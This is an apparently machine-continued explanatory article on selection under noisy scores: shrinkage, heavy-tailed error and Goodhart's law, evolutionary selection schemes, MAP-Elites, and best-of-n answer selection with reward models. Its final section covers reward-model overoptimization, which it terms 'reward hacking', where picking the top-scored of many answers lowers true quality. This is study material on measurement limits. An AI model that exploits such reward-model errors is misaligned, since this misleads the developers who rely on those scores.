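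When every candidate's error has the same standard deviation, the curse affects the forecast but not which candidate is the best bet. Each score overstates a lead by the same proportion, so the order is unchanged. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, likewise argues that the optimizer isn't necessarily making bad decisions, but that a naive estimate of their value is too optimistic.

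### When some scores are noisier than others

The top scorer can be the wrong choice when some candidates' scores contain more error than others'. Suppose a pool has two classes of 50 candidates. True values in both classes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the classes differ only in their scoring error.

| | Precise class | Noisy class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of error | 0.5 | 2 |
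| Standard deviation of scores | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| Average score of the top scorer | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Share of the top scorer's lead that is quality | 80% | 20% |
| Average true value of the top scorer | 2.0 | 1.0 |

A selector who picks the highest score will choose from the noisy class about 99% of the time and get a candidate whose true quality is about 1.0. Discarding the noisy half of the pool without looking at its scores would have doubled that quality to about 2.0.

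The remedy is to rank candidates by posterior mean, which is the average true value of candidates with a given score and a given amount of error. In the normal model, with a mean true value of m, it is

m + t²/(t² + e²) × (score − m).

This adjustment, a form of shrinkage, moves each score towards the average, and moves noisier scores further. In this example, the selector multiplies precise scores by 0.8 and noisy ones by 0.2, so a noisy candidate needs four times the score of a precise one to rank equally. On average, the top precise scorer has a posterior mean of 2.0 and the top noisy scorer 1.0, which is the correct order.

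In this model, the noisy class's scores spread twice as widely as the precise class's before shrinkage. Afterwards, its posterior means spread half as widely, because their standard deviation is t²/√(t² + e²), which falls as the error grows. The precise class therefore supplies the top candidate about 99% of the time after shrinkage, just as often as the noisy class did before.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a similar choice between charities. Fifteen "grounded" charities and fifteen "speculative" ones had the same average true effect, but the speculative estimates had four times the error. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, although the top grounded charity saved nearly twice as many lives on average. With shrinkage, the selector chose a grounded charity about 90% of the time and did better than it would have by always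 choosing the top scorer from either group.

Picking the highest adjusted estimate does not bring back the optimizer's curse, provided the adjustment is correct. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post about Smith and Winkler's remedy, objected that it should, since adjusted estimates are only another set of estimates. But a raw score is right on average over repeated scorings of one candidate, while the adjusted estimate, a posterior mean, is right on average over all the candidates that received the same score. Because the selector chooses by looking at scores, only the posterior mean is still right on average after the choice.

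### What the selector needs to know

To make the correction, the selector needs to know the average true value, the spread of true values and the size of each candidate's error. If errors are correlated, the selector also needs to know how strongly. titotal points out that the shrinkage factor depends only on the ratio of error to the spread of true values. A class of candidates with twice the error needs no extra shrinkage if its true values are also spread twice as widely.

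A rough estimate of the error size is sometimes enough to rank candidates correctly. In the two-class example, the noisy class's errors have a standard deviation of 2, but any assumed value above about 1.22 puts the two top scorers in the right order. If the selector assumed a value of 1, it would multiply noisy scores by 0.5 and wrongly prefer a noisy candidate with a score of 5.0.

A mistake about the average can be just as harmful. Suppose the noisy class is better by 2 on average. Its top candidate scores 7.0 and is worth 3.0, more than anything the precise class is likely to offer. A selector who shrinks that score towards 0 rather than 2 estimates its value at 1.4 and rejects the candidate. Shrinkage is therefore not a general reason to avoid uncertain candidates. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that such methods are sensitive to the assumed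 distribution of true values, and arguably more so after selection.

Scoring the same candidate several times can help estimate e², the variance of the error, from the differences between its scores. Subtracting e² from the variance of single scores across candidates then gives t², the variance of true quality. This works only for errors that change from one scoring to the next. If a reward model always overrates long answers, repeated scoring won't reveal the error, and the selector will count it as quality. titotal notes a related difficulty with charities, where the interventions with good data on their true effects are mostly the ones whose estimates were already fairly certain.

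### Selecting many candidates without noticing the difference

Unequal error also distorts selection when the selector keeps several candidates instead of one. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models a decision maker who admits a fixed share of applicants from two groups with the same distribution of true quality. The scores are unbiased, but they are noisier for one group, and the decision maker does not know this. For example, an admissions officer might find applicants from familiar schools easier to judge than those from abroad.

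If the decision maker admits fewer than half of the applicants, the noisy group is over-represented. If they admit more than half, it is under-represented, because its wide spread also puts more of its members at the very bottom. If they admit exactly half, the groups have equal admission rates.

Emelianov and colleagues prove that a quota which equalises the admission rates raises the average quality of those admitted, unless exactly half the candidates are admitted, in which case it changes nothing. To see how large the effect can be, suppose the two classes from the earlier example each make up half of a very large pool and the selector keeps the top 10%.

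| Rule | Noisy class selected | Precise class selected | Average true value of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 17.1% | 2.9% | 0.86 |
| Equal rates | 10% | 10% | 1.18 |
| Highest posterior means | 2.9% | 17.1% | 1.28 |

The quota achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement, and the selector needs to know only each candidate's class. Below one half, ranking by posterior mean goes further than the quota by selecting fewer noisy candidates than precise ones.

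The theorem requires the groups to have the same distribution of true quality. Emelianov and colleagues relaxed this condition using the results of 384,977 students in a 2009 Indian entrance exam. They treated the real grades as true quality and added artificial noise, with one to ten times as much in the women's scores as in the men's. Selecting men and women at equal rates raised average quality by up to about 30% when the women's scores were much noisier. It lowered average quality by about 2% for small selections when the noise was similar, because men had more of the highest real grades.

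A quota can also be slightly harmful if the selection only produces a shortlist and a second stage reveals each candidate's true quality. In their simulations with normally distributed quality, the loss never exceeded 2%, and it occurred when the shortlist was moderately longer than the final list. One reason is that a noisy score leaves a candidate's true quality more uncertain, so the candidate could still be exceptional. In the two-class example, the true values of noisy candidates with the same score have a standard deviation of 0.89, compared with 0.45 for precise ones. This uncertainty has no value to someone who must commit immediately, but someone who can test the candidates again can keep the exceptional ones and discard the rest.

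### When error has the heavier tail

When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a higher score always indicates a better candidate on average, but with other error distributions it may not. The next table gives the average true value of candidates whose scores reach a given level. In every column, true values are standard normal, and errors are independent of them with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, the chance of a very large error is inversely proportional to the cube of its size.

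| Score at least | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A candidate worth 2 needs an error of 8 to score 10, while a candidate worth 0 needs an error of 10. If errors are normally distributed, an error of at least 8 is about 80 million times as likely as one of at least 10, so the better candidate has a huge advantage. If they follow a power law, the smaller error is only 1.8 times as likely. For a score of 100, that ratio falls to 1.06, and quality hardly matters. Exponential error is the borderline case, in which a given difference in quality provides the same advantage at every high score.

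These high scores are also much more common when the error follows a power law. About one candidate in 1,000 scores above 10, compared with one in 1.3 trillion when the error is normal. With power-law error, keeping the top 6% of candidates, those scoring above 2, gives an average true value of 1.1, while keeping only the top 0.1% gives 0.3.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Let V be true value and X the error, so that the score is X + V. The theorem assumes that

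- X and V are independent, and V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, which roughly means that when the sum of two such errors is extremely large, one of them is responsible for nearly all of it;
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail: for some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero as t grows.

As t rises, the average true value of candidates scoring at least t then tends to the average of the whole population. In the limit, selecting for an extreme score gives no better average quality than picking at random. A companion theorem covers independent errors with tails thinner than any exponential, such as normal errors. If true value has no upper limit, the average true value of candidates scoring above t then grows without bound as t rises.

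As selection tightens, the true value of the top scorers can rise and then fall, so moderate selection may be better than extreme selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that when error has a thicker power-law tail than quality, score and true value become negatively correlated among the top scorers. The paper suggests keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true value. With a correlation of 0.9, this would allow discarding only about the bottom half. The rule seems too cautious. In the power-law example, where ρ is 0.71, it would forbid any selection, yet keeping the top 6% works well.

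Liu and Tsay describe similar patterns in models of business success. In James March's models, expected merit levels off once performance passes a certain point. In a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu, early luck reinforces itself, and exceptional success can indicate lower merit than moderate success.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The heavy-tail theorem's conclusion depends on whether true value or error has the heavier tail. If true value does, extreme scores mostly reflect real quality. This might be the case for trading profits or the value of inventions, where capping scores would discard information about the best candidates. A score with a fixed maximum, such as the share of tests passed, cannot have heavy-tailed error in the strict sense, but large errors can still determine which candidate wins.

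The independence of error and true value is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to be violated in practice, and show that light tails are not enough without it. In their counterexample, true values are standard normal. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others receive no error. Every score is unbiased and no tail is heavy, but nearly all very high scores come from mediocre candidates, because only their scores can be raised by error. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value of extreme scorers tends to 0, but the limit is actually 1, because among the candidates that receive errors, those with true values near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a very high score. In either case, the average levels off as scores increase.

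Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, calculate what happens when quality and error are normally distributed and correlated. If a is the variance of quality, b the variance of error and c their covariance, each extra point of score raises expected quality by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points. When c = 0, this is the familiar t²/(t² + e²). As long as quality varies more than error, the fraction is positive and selection helps. If error varies more, the fraction can be negative. For example, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 give −0.25, so the highest scorers tend to be worse than average. A reward model would make such errors if it overrated bad answers and underrated good ones.

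Selecting the top scorers can do even more harm when errors are heavy-tailed and depend on true quality. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, worse candidates tend to have larger errors, and the average true value of the top scorers falls to the lowest possible level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which this average falls without limit, although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality. These constructed examples do not show that real scoring systems behave this way.

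Direct evidence on reward models is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that strong optimisation against a reward model can lower true value, which light-tailed error independent of quality cannot explain. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on quality, though they say the reward models in those experiments may also have had heavier tails than the two they tested.

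## What does evolutionary selection favour when fitness is noisy?

An evolutionary algorithm is designed to improve a population of candidates over many generations. In each generation it scores the candidates, chooses some as parents, and fills the next population with copies of them, altering a few at random. A candidate's score is its fitness, which is noisy when it varies from run to run, as a poker strategy's score does when the cards change.

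When a candidate wins by luck, its copies usually have to compete again with new scores, so a single lucky score has little lasting effect. But a type of candidate that often produces very high scores can spread even if its average is poor, depending on how the algorithm chooses parents.

### Three ways to choose parents

Under proportional selection, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. Three candidates with scores of 1, 2 and 5 have chances of 1/8, 1/4 and 5/8. The scores can't be negative, and their absolute size matters, so adding 100 to each would bring all three chances close to one third.

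Truncation selection and tournament selection both use only the order of the scores. Truncation selection sorts the population by score, keeps a fixed top fraction, and gives each survivor an equal share of the next generation. Tournament selection draws k candidates at random, lets the highest scorer reproduce, and repeats until the next generation is full.

Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, calculated how fast good candidates spread when fitness has no noise. Tournaments of k candidates reduce the fraction of the population below a given level from Q to Q^k, the same rule that applies to the maximum of n draws. The top 1% grows in one generation to 2% with tournaments of two and to 9.6% with tournaments of ten. They estimate that the single best candidate takes over a population of 256 in about 10 generations with tournaments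 of two and in fewer than three with tournaments of 16.

### How noise slows a tournament

In *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, Miller and Goldberg (1995) used the expected maximum to model the strength of this pressure. If fitness is normally distributed with standard deviation t, the winner of a tournament of k is on average t × E(k) above the population mean. If the scores contain independent normal errors with standard deviation e, the winner's average advantage in true value falls to t²/√(t² + e²) × E(k), the formula from the previous section.

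The model was tested on OneMax, a simple problem in which a candidate is a string of zeros and ones and its fitness is the number of ones. A random string of 100 digits has 50 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Tournaments of two raise the average by 0.56 standard deviations, or 2.8 ones, in the first generation. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 reduces this gain to 2.0, and noise of 10 reduces it to 1.3. Larger tournaments can make up for the loss. With noise of 10, tournaments of six bring the gain back to 2.8.

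Noise slows progress more in later generations, when the candidates have become similar. Once 90% of the digits are ones, the standard deviation of fitness is about 3, and noise with a standard deviation of 5 reduces progress by about half, compared with 29% at the start. Miller and Goldberg found that their model accurately predicted the rate of convergence on OneMax for a wide range of tournament sizes and noise levels.

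Noise of this kind slows evolution but does not change which candidate it favours, because every candidate's score is equally noisy. Goschin and colleagues note that under added normal noise, the candidate with the highest mean also has the highest median. The choice of selection scheme matters more when some candidates' scores vary more than others.

### When tournaments reward risk

Suppose one entrant in a tournament has the same median score as its rivals, but its scores vary far more. It scores above all of them about half the time and below all of them the rest, so it wins about half of its tournaments, whatever their size. An equal share among k entrants would be 1/k, so the entrant gains nothing in tournaments of two but wins about five times its share in tournaments of ten.

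Less extreme variability has a similar but weaker effect. In the next table, the rivals' scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the variable entrant's scores are normal with the same mean and a larger standard deviation.

| Tournament size | Fair share | Entrant wins, standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 10 | Extremely large standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
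| 3 | 33% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 24% | 44% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 40% | 50% |

The extremely variable type keeps its advantage as it spreads. A single steady entrant facing nine opponents of this type wins only if all nine score low, which happens on average once in 512 tournaments.

A type with a worse average can also spread. The gamblers in the first example earn 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise lose 2, while steady agents always earn 1. A lone gambler wins 30% of its tournaments against steady agents, which is less than an equal share in tournaments of two or three agents and more than an equal share in larger ones. If a very large population contains both types and every agent runs again in each generation, the long-run result depends on the tournament size as follows.

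| Tournament size | Eventual share of gamblers |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 6 | 99% |
| 7 or more | 100% |

In tournaments of seven, selection therefore lowers the population's average score from at most 1 to −0.5. In tournaments of four, the two types coexist because each has an advantage when it is rare. When most entrants are gamblers, one of them usually succeeds, so an additional gambler adds little to the gamblers' combined chance of winning.

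Economists have studied the same process as a model of how attitudes to risk evolve. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, examined a long-standing conjecture that contests with a single winner breed risk-takers. In their model, a very large population divides at random into groups of m. Each member draws a score from its own type's distribution, and the highest scorer in each group leaves m offspring while the others leave none. Because the population is so large, this has the same effect as tournament selection.

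The conjecture can fail in small groups. For example, in contests between two, one type might always score 1 while the other scores 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. Both types have a mean of 1, but the steady one wins two thirds of the contests and takes over.

In sufficiently large groups, a type takes over if it is more likely than every other type to exceed any given score above some high threshold, regardless of the rest of its distribution. But the groups may have to be very large. For example, if a type beats its steady rivals only once in 1,000 attempts, then when it is rare, it gains only in groups of more than 1,000 members.

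The result changes when the whole population enters one contest and the single winner produces the entire next generation. Dekel and Scotchmer compare a type that scores 1 or 2 with equal probability and one that scores 0 or 2 with equal probability. In small random groups, the first type takes over because it wins whenever nobody scores 2. In a single contest among a large population, someone almost always scores 2, so a tie-break among the top scorers decides the winner and the first type's better low score makes almost no difference. With occasional mutations, each type dominates the population about half of the time.

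### What each scheme maximises

Goschin and colleagues worked out which type of candidate each scheme eventually favours in an infinite population. They then tested these predictions on Die4, the dice game from the first section, in which the player adds up rolls but loses everything on a 4.

Under proportional selection, each generation multiplies a type's share of the population by a factor proportional to its mean score. After t generations, its share is proportional to its starting share times its mean to the power t. The type with the highest mean therefore takes over, though this can take a long time if the means are close.

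In Die4, a player with a total of s who rolls again loses everything with probability 1/6 and otherwise adds 1, 2, 3, 5 or 6. The expected total after the roll is (5s + 17)/6, which exceeds s only when s is below 17 and equals s at 17. Totals only rise until the game ends, so once rolling stops being worthwhile it never becomes worthwhile again. Targets of 17 and 18 therefore give the highest mean, and proportional selection favours them.

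This result depends on the scale of the scores. If the algorithm transforms the scores before selection, it maximises the mean of the transformed scores instead. The mean of a squared score equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so squaring favours more variable scores. In Die4, one more roll raises the expected square when s² is less than 34s + 75, so the best target rises from 17 to 37.

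Truncation selection keeps only the top fraction q of candidates in each generation. Each type has a score that its members exceed with probability q, and selection eventually favours the type for which this score is highest. In any generation, a type grows if its members have a probability greater than q of reaching the cutoff for survival, and otherwise it shrinks. As the successful types spread, the cutoff rises until only one type can still reach it often enough.

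Keeping the top half therefore maximises the median score. In Die4, a target of 11 succeeds 51.8% of the time and a target of 12 succeeds 48.9% of the time, so a player aiming for 12 has a median score of zero. Keeping the top tenth selects a target of 42, which succeeds 10.2% of the time, compared with 9.7% for 43.

| Scheme | Favoured target | Chance of reaching it | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
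| Keep the top half | 11 | 52% | 6.5 |
| Proportional | 17 or 18 | 38% or 36% | 7.0 |
| Keep the top tenth | 42 | 10% | 4.4 |

A stricter cut thus selects a strategy that fails nine times out of ten and has a mean 37% below the best available.

Tournaments of two need not settle on any strategy. Between targets of 10, 16 and 22, with ties broken at random,

- 16 beats 10 in 53.5% of games;
- 22 beats 16 in 50.4%;
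- 10 beats 22 in 54.8%.

When both players reach their targets, the higher target wins. A target of 16 is reliable enough to beat 10 on average, and 22 is just reliable enough to beat 16. But 22 loses to 10 on average because it succeeds only 29% of the time, compared with 54% for 10. In the infinite-population model, the three strategies therefore rise and fall in turn.

Dekel and Scotchmer found a similar cycle among three lotteries. Larger tournaments remove the cycle in Die4 because they reward high scores more than reliability. In tournaments of ten, a lone player aiming for 22 beats nine players aiming for 10 about 29% of the time, while a lone player aiming for 10 beats nine aiming for 22 about 3% of the time.

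The proofs for proportional and truncation selection assume continuous scores and no mutation, whereas Die4 has whole-number scores and the simulations included mutation. The results still matched the predictions well. Goschin and colleagues ran populations of 100, restricted to targets of 10, 16 and 22, for 1,000 generations and repeated this 20 times. Keeping the top tenth consistently led to 22, and keeping the top half to 10. Proportional selection strongly favoured 16, and so did tournaments of two, but with much more fluctuation.

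They also allowed every target from 1 to 64 and varied the population size. When the algorithm kept the top half, 200 individuals were enough for the predicted target to dominate in the vast majority of runs. Keeping the top tenth required more than 1,000, and the results were very noisy below 400. Proportional selection in small populations produced a spread of targets around the best one, as expected, since the mean score for a target of 16 is only about 0.3% below the maximum.

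Averaging several games for each score makes strict truncation less risky. With 100 games per score, keeping the top tenth would favour a target of about 20 instead of 42. That is still above 17, because even an average over 100 games varies enough to favour a risky strategy.

### Lucky elites in MAP-Elites

In the schemes so far, every candidate gets a new score in each generation. Elitist algorithms keep their best candidates from one generation to the next, and if they also keep the old scores, a candidate that scored well by luck can stay in the population.

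MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, has this problem. It belongs to a family called quality-diversity algorithms, which look for a collection of good solutions that behave differently. For instance, a walking robot with many gaits can switch to another one if a leg breaks. MAP-Elites divides the range of possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution found for each cell, called its elite. In each round it

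1. picks elites at random and alters them to make new solutions;
2. evaluates each new solution once, measuring both its score and its behaviour;
3. places the solution in the matching cell if that cell is empty or the new score beats the elite's.

*Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) describes two ways luck distorts the collection. A solution with a lucky score can keep out a better one. If 100 equally good solutions have competed for a cell, the elite's recorded score overstates its true value by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, and a better newcomer scored without such luck may not beat it. A solution whose behaviour is mismeasured can also occupy a cell where it doesn't belong, so the collection seems more diverse than it is.

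Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues (2020) measured the second effect in *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms*. They used MAP-Elites to evolve controllers for simulated drone swarms that had to survey an area, maintain a communication network and locate a radio transmitter at the same time. The grid had 10,000 cells, defined by performance on these three tasks. Within a cell, controllers competed on a score that rewarded gentle movement. This score came directly from the controller's settings and contained no noise, so luck could only affect a controller by putting it in the wrong cell.

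The researchers ran the search with 1, 5 or 10 evaluations per controller. They then re-evaluated every controller in the finished collections, moved each to its corrected cell, and counted how many remained.

| Evaluations during the search | Controllers found | Left after 20 new evaluations each | Left after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 823 (28%) | 700 (24%) |
| 5 | 1,957 | 857 (44%) | 724 (37%) |
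| 10 | 1,841 | 859 (47%) | 743 (40%) |

The search with single evaluations seemed to find 980 more controllers than the search with five, but had slightly fewer after re-evaluation. Engebraaten and colleagues warn that the reduced collections can't be compared with those from a search that uses 20 evaluations throughout. A full search tests 40,000 controllers, while the re-evaluation covered only the two or three thousand already in a collection and didn't test new ones to fill the gaps that opened up. The 28% figure therefore doesn't mean that only 823 cells could be filled reliably.

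They also tested selected controllers 1,000 times each. Controllers at the edge of the collection were often there because of unusual results that were far from their average behaviour. The researchers therefore thought MAP-Elites may be biased towards highly variable solutions, because these occasionally land in cells that are hard to reach. This explanation is plausible, but they did not compare the variability of accepted and rejected controllers to test it.

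The simplest remedy is to evaluate every new solution several times before it enters the grid. This takes a lot of computation and, according to *Extract-QD Framework* (2025), may also hinder the search by rejecting fragile solutions that could have led to better ones.

Adaptive sampling, a method by Justesen and colleagues, allocates evaluations more selectively. A newcomer can replace an elite only if it is still ahead after as many evaluations as the elite has had. Each time a newcomer fails, the method evaluates the elite again, so solutions that survive for a long time get increasingly accurate scores.

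Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, avoid repeated evaluation. Each cell in their method holds up to 50 solutions instead of one. A new solution always enters its cell, and if the cell is full, it replaces a random occupant regardless of their scores. To choose a parent, the algorithm picks a random cell and then uses proportional selection within it.

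A lucky score cannot keep a solution in place indefinitely, because a newcomer may replace it at any time. A good solution in the right cell survives through its offspring, since its slightly altered copies tend to land in the same cell and its higher scores make it a parent more often. If a solution is in the wrong cell, most of its offspring land elsewhere and it eventually disappears. Over time, the occupants of a cell therefore act as repeated tests of similar solutions.

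Flageat and Cully compared the methods on a mathematical test function, a simulated robot arm with eight joints and a simulated six-legged robot, adding noise to both scores and behaviour. Ordinary MAP-Elites placed fewer than 20% of its elites in the correct cell, while the deep grid placed about 80% correctly. Adaptive sampling did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites when elites had to stay in the cell where they first landed, because well-tested solutions then blocked cells where they did not belong. It did much better when elites could move to other cells.

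The deep grid also had the highest total quality after correction, but by a smaller margin, because each cell's result was an average over its occupants. The comparison may slightly favour the deep grid, because the researchers tuned its mutation rate and used a standard one for the other methods. They gave every solution the same amount of noise, so the experiments don't show how well the deep grid would handle a mix of steady and highly variable solutions.

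Some theoretical work supports giving up elites in noisy problems. Lehre and Qin proved that, in several noisy settings, non-elitist algorithms solve OneMax and another standard test problem in less time than the best previous results had guaranteed.

More accurate averages don't make a variable solution reproducible. A robot controller that lands in the right place on average may miss it on every run. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) presents a tool that makes the solutions in a finished collection more reproducible. Flageat and colleagues found that a version of MAP-Elites that creates half of its new solutions with reinforcement learning also produced highly reproducible ones, although nobody had designed it for noise. They had expected this because the learning step draws on many recorded experiences, so a single lucky run has less influence.

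### Choosing the final individual

At the end of a run, the user often needs just one candidate. *On Selecting the Best Individual in Noisy Environments* (Jaśkowski and Kotłowski, 2008) compares ways of choosing it with a fixed number of evaluations. The usual method evaluates every candidate equally often and picks the one with the highest average. This is sensible for estimating every candidate's fitness, but it uses most of the evaluations on candidates that have little chance of being the best.

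When the evaluation budget is fixed, noise can make the winner from a larger pool worse. Suppose that true values have a standard deviation of 1, single scores have errors with a standard deviation of 8, and the budget is 8,192 evaluations. With 64 candidates, each gets 128 evaluations, and the winner's true value averages about 1.9. With 1,024 candidates, each gets only 8 evaluations, and the winner's true value averages about 1.1, although the best candidate in that pool has a true value of about 3.2.

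One alternative that Jaśkowski and Kotłowski tested evaluates every candidate a few times, discards the lower half, and repeats this until one remains. Another evaluates every candidate once, then gives each further evaluation to the candidate whose position relative to the leader is least certain. To find that candidate, it multiplies the squared gap between each candidate's average and the leader's by the number of times the candidate has been evaluated, and picks the smallest result. For the leader, it uses the gap to the runner-up.

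In simulations with normally distributed fitness and noise, the halving method did significantly better than equal division. In most settings, the second method came close to a benchmark procedure that was given the true distributions of fitness and noise.

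## Which answers win when a reward model picks the best of many?

A language model that solves a maths problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, by the earlier formula for pass-or-fail scoring, 1 − (1 − p)^n. A perfect checker will always pick a correct answer if there is one, so this is also the chance that the final answer is correct. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts grows.

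Programs that check formal proofs come close to this ideal. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that most domains have nothing comparable, so selectors rely on unit tests, reward models or other language models, all of which make mistakes. A reward model selects a correct answer only if one exists among the candidates and outscores every incorrect one. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that a correct one exists, but also adds more incorrect answers that might win.

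### What a reward model learns

To train a reward model, developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. An answer that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by 3 points has a 95% chance. Developers then train the reward model to give scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

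The reward model's training depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt would leave the fit unchanged, so a score of 4 on one question and a score of 6 on another may not be comparable. The training pairs also consist mostly of ordinary answers, so answers like those best-of-10,000 selects, which outscore 9,999 others, are very rare in the data.

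### True quality can rise and then fall

Measuring how this affects quality requires knowing the true value of a huge number of answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) instead used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" models on those labels. They then used the proxies to pick the best of n answers and graded the winners with the gold model.

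As n grew, the proxy score of the winner kept rising, while its gold score rose and then fell. The gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the divergence K = ln n − (n − 1)/n, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction.

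In the formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value, where K is four times as large. Since K grows with the logarithm of n, the decline takes many more answers than the rise. If quality peaked at 10 answers, it would return to the level of a random answer at about 740.

Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance. When a larger language model wrote the answers, selection improved them less because they were better to begin with, but their quality peaked at nearly the same K.

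Independent, normally distributed error cannot explain the fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the error must have another distribution or that something else is also going wrong. Their gold model is a stand-in for human judgment, and it shares its GPT-3 architecture with the proxies. People's ratings might therefore differ from a proxy's in ways that the gold model's ratings would not.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how the useful amount of selection depends on the training data. Their argument is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in their simplified model the selector learns nothing about any others. It therefore can't gain more than it would by finding the best of those 2M. If s is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt and σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, the gain is at most

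σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2sM)).

Because K is close to ln n − 1 for large n, this suggests that n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, so ten times as much preference data would justify about ten times as many answers. The bound is a guide rather than a literal limit, because real reward models generalise to answers that nobody compared. It explains why the gain must level off, but not why quality would fall.

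### The best correct answer against the best incorrect one

For problems with a definite right answer, Yano and colleagues explain the fall as a contest between two groups:

1. The language model writes n answers, of which about np are correct and n(1 − p) are incorrect.
2. The reward model scores them all.
3. The selector returns a correct answer only if the best-scoring correct answer beats the best-scoring incorrect one.

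Both top scores rise as n grows. If scores in each group are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and incorrect answers, the two top scores average μ_c + σ_c E(np) and μ_w + σ_w E(n(1 − p)). This is the same comparison as the earlier one between steady and variable candidates, with wrong answers now as the variable group.

Moving from one answer to two improves accuracy if the correct answer wins more than half of the pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect answer, since the reward model's choice matters only in those pairs. If the scores are normally distributed, this happens whenever μ_c is greater than μ_w. As the number of answers grows, the group with the larger variance eventually wins, whatever the means. Combining the two conditions gives four patterns. The last column below applies them to real reward scores, using the means and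 variances that Yano and colleagues measured.

| Scores of correct answers, compared with incorrect ones | Accuracy as n grows | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|
| Higher mean, wider spread | Rises throughout | 18% |
| Higher mean, narrower spread | Rises, then falls | 71% |
| Lower mean, wider spread | Falls, then rises | 1% |
| Lower mean, narrower spread | Falls throughout | 10% |

Yano and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for accuracy that rises and then falls. To estimate when the turn comes, they use the crossover formula from the second section, which for correct and incorrect answers is

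n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Even when correct answers have the wider spread of scores, a reward model reduces failures far more slowly than a perfect checker as n grows. Apart from slower-changing terms, the failure rate is proportional to 1/n^k, where k = (σ_c/σ_w)² − 1. If the means are equal and the correct answers' standard deviation is 1.2 times as large, going from 100 answers to 1,000 reduces failures by a factor of about 2.5. With a perfect checker and p = 5%, the same increase takes the failure rate from 0.6% to practically nothing.

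### A worked example

One row of their statistics is for Llama-3-8B's answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, scored by a reward model called RAMO. Correct answers had a mean score of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49, and incorrect ones had a mean of −4 and a variance of 1.4. The means differ by 1.2 and the standard deviations, 0.70 and 1.18, differ by 0.483, so n* is exp(1.2² / (2 × 0.483²)), or about 22.

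The whole accuracy curve can be calculated if one assumes that the scores are normal and that half of the answers are correct.

| Answers, n | Accuracy with a perfect checker | Accuracy with the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 65% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 75% |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 69% |
| 128 | over 99.9% | 56% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 31% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 8% |

Accuracy peaks at seven or eight answers and falls back to 50% at around 225. The estimate of 22 lies between these two points.

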